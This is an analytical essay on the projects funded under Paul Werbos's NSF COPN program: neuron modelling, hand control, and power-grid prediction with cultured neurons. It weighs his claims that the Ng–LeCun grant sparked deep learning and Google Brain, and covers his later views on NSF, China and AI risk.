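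No accurate model of a neuron that fires repeatedly can satisfy the guarantee of stability, because two copies of a rhythmic system that start out of step stay out of step. Manchester, Tobenkin and Wang (2011) therefore relaxed the guarantee in *Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stable Limit Cycles via Convex Optimization*. Their models had to return to the same cycle after a disturbance, but not to the same point in the cycle at the same time. When they applied three increasing steps of current to a neuron, the older method gave a model that settled at an average voltage and stopped spiking. The new model reproduced the spikes, most of them at nearly the right moment, with only three variables to describe the cell's state. It also did well on held-out recordings with more complicated currents.

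Both papers acknowledge the COPN grant. Their method is a technological advance that engineers could use for any system that oscillates, including fluid flows and electronic circuits. It contributes less to understanding how brains learn. The researchers recorded from single cells with a glass pipette, rather than from a network with the planned array. In the 2010 experiment, they also used drugs to block signals from other neurons, which made the cell easier to model but cut it off from the circuit that the project was supposed to study. They did not train living cells in either study.

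Progress on recording came from a somewhat different technology. Jorgolli and Robinson's *Vertical nanowire electrode array* described a Harvard chip with upright nanowires that could record from inside rat neurons, stimulate them and map several of the connections between them. Scaling up to hundreds of cells was still a goal. The later chip that Burrows wrote about recorded from thousands of connected neurons, well beyond what Tedrake's team had promised. Park worked on both chips, so the COPN grant may have helped, but this is unconfirmed. Nobody appears to have then tried to train a living circuit on a robotics benchmark.

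### Controlling the hand

Francisco Valero-Cuevas of the University of Southern California led the project on the hand, with Emanuel Todorov of UC San Diego, Yoky Matsuoka of the University of Washington and Chang Liu of Northwestern. They asked how people achieve skillful, approximately optimal control of the hand despite its complexity. Seven muscles pull on the index finger, but its joints can move in only four independent ways, so the brain can produce the same fingertip force with many combinations of muscle activity. Under a theory of optimal control, it should choose, for example, the combination that does the task accurately with the least effort.

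Valero-Cuevas had already developed a robotic hand, and the team planned to give it a skin with a hundred touch sensors. According to the abstract on Grantome, they would test their learning algorithms on this hand, on recordings of people doing the same tasks, on computer simulations of hands, and on cadaver hands that a computer moved by pulling the tendons. They wanted the same algorithms to explain human movement and to improve on the best robotic manipulation.

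Of the four plans, this one came closest to what COPN had asked for, since success would have meant a single theory that passed tests in both biology and engineering. Using cadaver hands was clever because they have human anatomy but no brain, so any pattern in how they behave must come from the anatomy or from the computer's commands.

Jason Kutch and Valero-Cuevas used this kind of setup in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies* (2012). The work matches the plan so well that the grant probably supported it. Many researchers believed that the brain simplifies control by activating muscles in fixed groups, called synergies. Their main evidence was that recordings of muscle activity show a few recurring patterns. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas attached motors to all seven tendons of the index finger in four cadaver arms. The motors kept each tendon under a tension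 of 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram, while an experimenter moved the finger and the equipment recorded how far each tendon traveled.

The lengths of the seven muscles cannot vary freely, because they depend on the joints. For small movements,

Δs = R Δq

where Δq lists the four joint movements, Δs lists the seven changes in muscle length, and R describes the anatomy. Seven numbers thus depend on only four. Now suppose that each muscle simply resists being stretched, with no coordination between muscles at all. Their activity will still show just a few patterns, and a researcher could easily mistake these for groups that the brain had created. This does not prove that synergies are absent from the brain, but it shows that a common kind of evidence for them is weaker than it looked. For COPN's purposes that is a modest gain in understanding, and it concerns how the body constrains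 movement more than how the brain learns to control it.

The possible gain in technology is much larger but harder to trace. In the years around this grant, Todorov developed MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning now use. The project included simulated hands, so a link to MuJoCo is plausible in both subject and timing. But it is unconfirmed whether the grant paid for any of the software, and Todorov had other reasons to build it. It is also unclear whether the robotic hand with its new skin ever outperformed other robots, the practical test the team had set itself.

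### Predicting a power grid with living neurons

The last project had the closest ties to Werbos's earlier work. A few years before, he had praised its three engineers for their control of turbogenerators. They were Ganesh Venayagamoorthy and Donald Wunsch of the Missouri University of Science and Technology (Missouri S&T) and Ronald Harley of Georgia Tech. Steve Potter, a Georgia Tech neuroscientist who joined them, grew networks of brain cells in dishes with electrodes that could stimulate the cells and record their responses.

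Potter's group had already used such networks to control simulated animals and simple robots. Those tasks involved very few quantities, sometimes only one. A power grid has thousands that affect each other, and a controller must handle them as they change. The team therefore presented the project as a way to study spatial complexity, the second stage of Werbos's roadmap.

Venayagamoorthy argued that ordinary neural networks broke down as engineers made them larger. In Missouri S&T's *This is your grid on brains* (2008), he said that they learned slowly and sometimes made short-sighted decisions. If a storm took out a transmission line, they could not find the problem fast enough to restore the system. He hoped to learn how to do better from living networks, which cope well with uncertainty.

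A simulator in Rolla, Missouri, modeled a power grid in real time and sent signals about voltage and speed over a fast internet link to thousands of rat brain cells in Atlanta, more than 600 miles away. The researchers would train the cells to recognize the signals and predict what the grid would do next. They would then describe the changes in the cells mathematically and build the same principles into software, which they called biologically inspired artificial neural networks. No living cells would run a real grid. In May 2010 the collaborators met in Potter's laboratory for four days, and Georgia Tech's *Modeling control of the electric power grid on the brain* (2010) described software the researchers still hoped to create.

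The Rolla laboratory could simulate a grid the size of Nigeria's, or part of the combined grid of New England and New York. After the simulations, the team planned to test its methods on real grids in Mexico, Brazil, China, Nigeria, Singapore and South Africa. The grant's abstract put the practical limit on wind power at about 20%, and suggested that better algorithms and enough storage could let the United States and China eliminate carbon dioxide emissions from electricity generation.

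By 2013 Venayagamoorthy had moved to Clemson University and the team had some results. NSF's *Engineers Use Brain Cells to Power Smart Grid* reported that the researchers had "taught" a living network to respond to complex data, had used the findings in their artificial networks, and were using those networks to control synchronous generators connected to a power system. It gave no figures for the accuracy of the cells' predictions, the number of generators or the size of the power system. The Nigeria-sized grid describes what the simulator could handle, not the size of the problem that the neurons solved.

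It is also unclear how much the living cells contributed. A computer has to translate the cells' electrical responses into a prediction, and a well-fitted translation can account for much of the accuracy even if the cells learn nothing. The researchers would need to show that training changed the cells. The obvious test of the software is to compare it with an ordinary neural network of similar size on the same grid. NSF reported neither check. Venayagamoorthy, Wunsch and Harley had also controlled physical generators before COPN without living neurons, so doing it again with new software is only weak evidence that the biology helped.

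The project may well have made progress toward both of COPN's goals, but NSF's description is too vague to show how much. It also mentions no tests on working grids in any of the six countries, and Venayagamoorthy still described smarter grid control as a hope for the future.

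## What did Werbos later say the funding had done, and does the evidence agree?

Werbos's later accounts focus mainly on the Ng–LeCun grant, one of the four COPN projects. In the blog post *Deep Learning and the "New AI"*, Werbos (2017) wrote that NSF actions he led had "actually caused the great rediscovery" of neural networks by computer scientists. A biography on the website To Save the World dates the resulting revolution to 2009. In *Seeing the Sky*, an abstract for a conference talk, Werbos (2026) still described deep learning as a revolution "started by NSF research grant 0835878".

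He gave the fullest version to Marks, in the interview that Mind Matters News released around June 2021. In the mid-2000s, he said, prominent computer scientists regarded neural networks as a dead end, and the field's leading textbook listed problems that neural networks would never solve. When he wanted to fund Ng and LeCun, people objected that the project was not innovative enough, because the team would use old algorithms on problems others had already studied. Some threatened to sue him. He argued for an exception under the rules and got it. By his account, the team then broke several records, and Ng took the results to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who realized that his teachers had been wrong.

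Werbos is the only known source for the dispute. He has not named the people who threatened to sue or explained what legal claim they could have made. In his 2023 *Response Submitted to NSF/TIP request for guidance on new roadmap*, he wrote that he had pushed the grant through "several types of friction and inertia", but he did not mention a lawsuit.

Parts of the story are plausible. EFRI asked reviewers whether a project could produce a major leap in engineering, so a lack of innovation was an obvious objection. The award's abstract on Grantome also described the brain experiments, not the algorithms, as "the most transformative aspect" of the work, so a reviewer who cared mainly about machine learning could fairly have asked what was new. The "exception" may have been just the written justification that any program director needed to override a panel.

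### Had deep learning already begun?

If the algorithms were old, as the critics say, the grant cannot have created the methods, which is a problem for Werbos's larger claim. Werbos would probably agree that the methods came earlier, since he also says he funded many-layered networks in the 1990s. His claim makes more sense as one about acceptance, that the grant produced the results that changed computer scientists' minds.

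But some minds had changed before NSF made the award. According to the award's abstract, the project would draw on "new models of deep belief learning", a reference to work that Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto published in 2006. Networks with many layers were then hard to train, so Hinton's group trained them one layer at a time. The first layer learned to model the raw data without labels, the second learned to model the first layer's output, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusted the whole network, starting from much better weights than random ones.

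Each layer in that stack was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simplified form of a network that Hinton had helped to invent in the 1980s. Werbos told Marks that the Boltzmann machine "basically didn't work". He may have meant the original version, which was very slow to train. Even so, the research funded by the grant he credits with the revolution built partly on the simplified version.

Ng's interest also predates the grant. He has described a lunch with Hinton at a conference in about 2005, where Hinton sketched an argument on a napkin. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, and a person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds. If each connection stores just one bit, the brain has to learn

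10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 10⁵ bits per second

An argument that Ng called crude persuaded him to work on learning without labels. The argument was that no parent gives a child 100,000 labels a second, so most learning must come from unlabeled sights and sounds.

### What did the grant pay for?

Werbos told Marks that the team "broke the world's record on A, B, C, D and E", but he did not say what A to E were. The link between the grant and any such records remains unconfirmed. Testing it would require checking the papers that Ng's and LeCun's groups published between 2009 and 2012, including the acknowledgments, to see which results the grant supported and who else funded them.

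If the four laboratories had split the grant of about $2 million evenly over four years, each would have received $125,000 a year. That is enough to support a few students, who can do important work, but it is unlikely to have been the only support for two large machine learning groups. An acknowledgment would show that the grant contributed to a result, but not that the result depended on it.

The most relevant work is a set of experiments by Adam Coates, a student in Ng's group at Stanford, who plotted the performance of learning algorithms against their size and found that bigger ones did better. Ng has said that this chart gave him the confidence to join Sebastian Thrun in proposing a much larger project to Google, and that friends warned him it was a bad career move. Quoc Le, another of Ng's students, has said that the same chart drew him into the project. If the COPN grant paid for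 those experiments, Werbos can fairly claim a part in the origin of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. If it didn't, he can say only that he funded Ng at about the right time.

### Who persuaded Google?

Werbos's evidence on this point is a talk Brin gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017. Werbos's 2026 abstract refers readers to the page *What is Mind?*, where he directs them to the talk.

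Brin confirmed that the skepticism existed. In the World Economic Forum's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin* (2017), he recalled that when he trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s, "everybody knew that AI didn't work", neural networks included. But he gave a different account of what happened next. According to Kuo's *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin* (2017), Brin oversaw Google Brain as head of Google X and paid it little attention. When Jeff Dean, one of its lead researchers, told him that the computer had made a picture of a cat, Brin brushed him off. Neither summary of the talk mentions Ng or NSF, though Brin may have said more than they include.

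Brin told much the same story eight years later in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025). He recalled telling Dean to do whatever he wanted, and credited Dean's passion for neural networks, which he thought went back to a college experiment. Dean had written his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks on many processors at once. He had hoped that 64 times as much computing power would make them useful. He later estimated that they had needed about a million times as much, and that computers reached that level around 2008.

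Ng still played a large part in starting the project. According to the *Timeline of Google Brain*, he ran into Dean in a Google kitchen in early 2011 and told him about an internal experiment with neural networks. Dean joined part-time, and Ng brought in Le. So Werbos is right that Ng took deep learning from Stanford to Google, but probably wrong that Ng's earlier results convinced Brin. By his own account, Brin was still unconvinced when the project was already running in his division.

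Werbos's account has also grown over time. At Davos, Brin said, "I didn't pay attention to it at all, to be perfectly honest." In a blog post a week later, Werbos wrote only that Brin had been surprised by recent breakthroughs. In the Marks interview, Werbos said that Ng had shown Brin that neural networks worked. By 2023, Werbos was saying that Brin had described how he "initiated" the revolution after seeing the outcomes of the COPN grant.

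The cat came from an experiment Google ran on its own computers. Le and his colleagues trained a very large network on unlabeled YouTube images, and one of its units learned to respond strongly to cats. Fortune (2017) reported that Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, called this 2012 result the moment that changed everything. In its announcement, Google stressed how well such systems could scale and said they had plenty of room to grow, since an adult brain has around 100 trillion connections. The experiment took ideas from Stanford, but an NSF grant of this size could not have paid for it.

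### Other routes to the same revolution

Even a confirmed link between the grant and Google Brain would not show that the grant caused deep learning's rise, because other groups were working on deep learning separately. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had supported a network of researchers around Hinton, including LeCun, since 2004. The US defense research agency DARPA had funded LeCun's work on robots that learned to see obstacles, and started a program called Deep Learning in 2009.

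Speech recognition was the first big practical success. In 2009, two of Hinton's students used a deep network to identify speech sounds and beat the best earlier results on a standard test. Microsoft, IBM and Google took up the method, and by 2012 Google was using it in Android phones.

Then came ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs had to name the object in a photograph. The standard measure was how often the right answer was missing from a program's five best guesses:

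| Year | Entry | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Best entry, without a deep network | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Hinton's group | 16.4% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |

For comparison, a person who tried the task got 5.1% wrong. After the 2012 result, most researchers in computer vision switched to deep networks within a few years.

The winning 2012 network learned from labeled images and ran on two gaming graphics cards. It was a convolutional network, the kind LeCun had developed at Bell Labs about 20 years before COPN, so his large contribution to the victory came before the program. Google Brain had meanwhile put much of its early effort into learning without labels. Ng later said that this was the wrong emphasis for the time, but that the emphasis on scale was right.

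If NSF had turned the grant down, Hinton's group would very probably still have won in 2012, and speech recognition would still have improved. Google might have started later, and deep learning would then have reached industry by a slightly different route at about the same time.

### The best case for Werbos

Werbos has a good case for the smaller claim that he showed good judgment in choosing whom to fund, whether or not the grant changed history. He backed neural networks for two decades while many computer scientists thought they did not work, and Brin's recollection of the 1990s supports his account of how common that view was. In 2008, four years before the ImageNet result, he helped to provide about $2 million to a team that included two of the people who would lead the field. Ng later helped to start Google Brain, and X, the division that housed it, says that the group's work was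 central in moving deep learning from universities into commerce.

Werbos also admitted to Marks that he was not backing convolutional networks when he first heard of them and did not really understand them until the late 1990s. He credited the idea to the Bell Labs group, with LeCun as a key member, and correctly objected when Marks attributed it to Hinton.

Werbos himself eventually did some of the work on the grant's other aim, which was to find out how the cortex learns. He told Marks that once he retired he would do "what I wanted other people to do that they never did." With Yeshua Davis, he analyzed recordings of brain activity from the laboratory of the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. In a 2016 paper, they reported regular cycles in which signals ran forward and then backward through the prefrontal cortex. Werbos considers this strong evidence for his theory over more traditional ones.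 Backpropagation would produce this sort of pattern, but the pattern doesn't show whether the backward signals change connections, a question the COPN team had also faced.

### China and the 2014 roadmap

Werbos presented his four-stage roadmap to mouse-level intelligence at a 2014 conference in Beijing. According to the interview with Mind Matters News, the Chinese government "really listened" and started a new program. An American intelligence official at the talk said the United States had to stop this work. Werbos said the line of research then ended in the US and expanded in China.

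In 2023, Werbos named Tsinghua University, China's main science funding agency and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the leaders of that effort. He wrote that the effort had put China ahead of the US in many crucial technologies, and that he had seen Chinese systems for intercepting objects in space that were more advanced than anything American groups had mastered.

He did not name the official, the Chinese program or any canceled American grant. He told Marks that the official had not revealed his full plan, and called his own evidence about what followed circumstantial. China has invested heavily in brain-inspired computing since then, but it had many reasons to, and no Chinese source is known to credit his talk. The American half of the claim is too strong if he means the whole subject, because US universities and companies kept working on reinforcement learning and learned models of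 the world. He may mean only his own area of NSF, but even there, the same 2023 document calls BRAID, a later EFRI topic on brain-inspired engineering, an important positive step.

### Why he left NSF

Werbos described NSF at its best as the "greatest true temple of truth in the history of humanity." By his account, it began to change in about 2013. The following year he attended two meetings with outside stakeholders who had very large financial commitments and wanted quite different things from NSF than it had given them before. He decided he would rather retire than do what they asked.

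His account of the meetings and his reaction to them is first-hand, although he did not say who the stakeholders were or what they wanted. But he called his explanation a theory and, in the longer interview, "speculation". He thinks that university deans and the American Physical Society had protected NSF from political pressure until about 2013, when money in Washington politics overcame them. Of the colleagues who agreed that something had gone wrong, some blamed President Obama and others a Republican politician.

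Congress did put unusual pressure on NSF in 2013. It restricted the agency's political science grants, and some House Republicans wanted new tests for what NSF could fund. This fits the timing in Werbos's account, but the dispute was mostly about social science and the choice of grants, not about companies seeking favors from the engineering directorate.

His memory is a reason for some caution. When Marks asked what position Vannevar Bush had held at NSF, Werbos answered, "I think he was the first director." Bush wrote *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report that led to the agency's creation, but its first director was the physicist Alan Waterman. Werbos did correctly reject Marks's suggestion that John F. Kennedy had founded NSF in response to Sputnik. The Mind Matters News transcript has him working in "Boston", which is almost certainly a transcription error for Ballston, the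 Virginia neighborhood where NSF then had its offices. Werbos tends to be more reliable on the broad outline of events than on who did what, which is what his claims about the Ng–LeCun grant mostly depend on.

### The genie and the bottle

Werbos also connects the grant to the dangers of advanced AI. In his 2017 post, he called the deep learning that began with the grant "just the first step" in a stream of technology whose risks and opportunities were much greater than people imagined. He recalled Jasper Lupo of DARPA saying in 1988 that neural networks were "bigger than the nuclear bomb", and wrote that he had not realized at the time how precise those words were. He thought the next generation of networks could lead to systems that outsmart human brains, and he hoped people would be careful in releasing this technology.

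Werbos left open whether the work should stop. In the same post, he took seriously an argument from *Scientific American* that humanity needs true AI quickly, before corrupt or confused politicians use simpler computer systems to lock in control from above. But he also worried about the wrong people getting the technology.

By 2023, Werbos listed artificial general intelligence, combined with the internet and connected devices, among the threats to humanity's existence. He expected people to build superintelligence "one way or another" and hoped humans could develop their own minds enough to keep some balance with it. He supported a proposed United Nations agency on AI but doubted it would have the technical knowledge it needed, and he wanted NSF to help provide that knowledge. He was also seeking a patent on a quantum form of general intelligence, which he said he would use to accelerate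 the field.
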